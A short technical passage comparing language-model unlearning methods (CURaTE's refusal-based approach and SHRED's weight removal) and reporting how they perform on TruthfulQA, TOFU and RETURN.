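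CURaTE doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage the skills inside the model. It can harm performance on harmless prompts only by wrongly refusing them, so tests on prompts unlike the forgotten material are of little use for measuring that harm. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score on lookalike questions, which are harmless but resemble the forgotten ones, fell by 15%. The same test on TOFU shows almost no loss, but it is easier than it sounds because the instructions for writing its lookalike questions forbid proper names, so none of them can mention a forgotten author. RETURN, a benchmark about real people, is more demanding because the system must forget ten facts about each person and keep ten others. CURaTE's performance there fell very little over ten rounds of requests.

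A developer who controls access to a model and only needs it to refuse certain questions therefore doesn't need a retain set for each request. SHRED can remove memorised documents from the weights without a retain set, if some loss of related knowledge is acceptable. Hu and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency, but their main results include no tests of code or long mathematical solutions. Removing knowledge of a field such as hazardous virology still requires retain data, because neither method has succeeded at that task.
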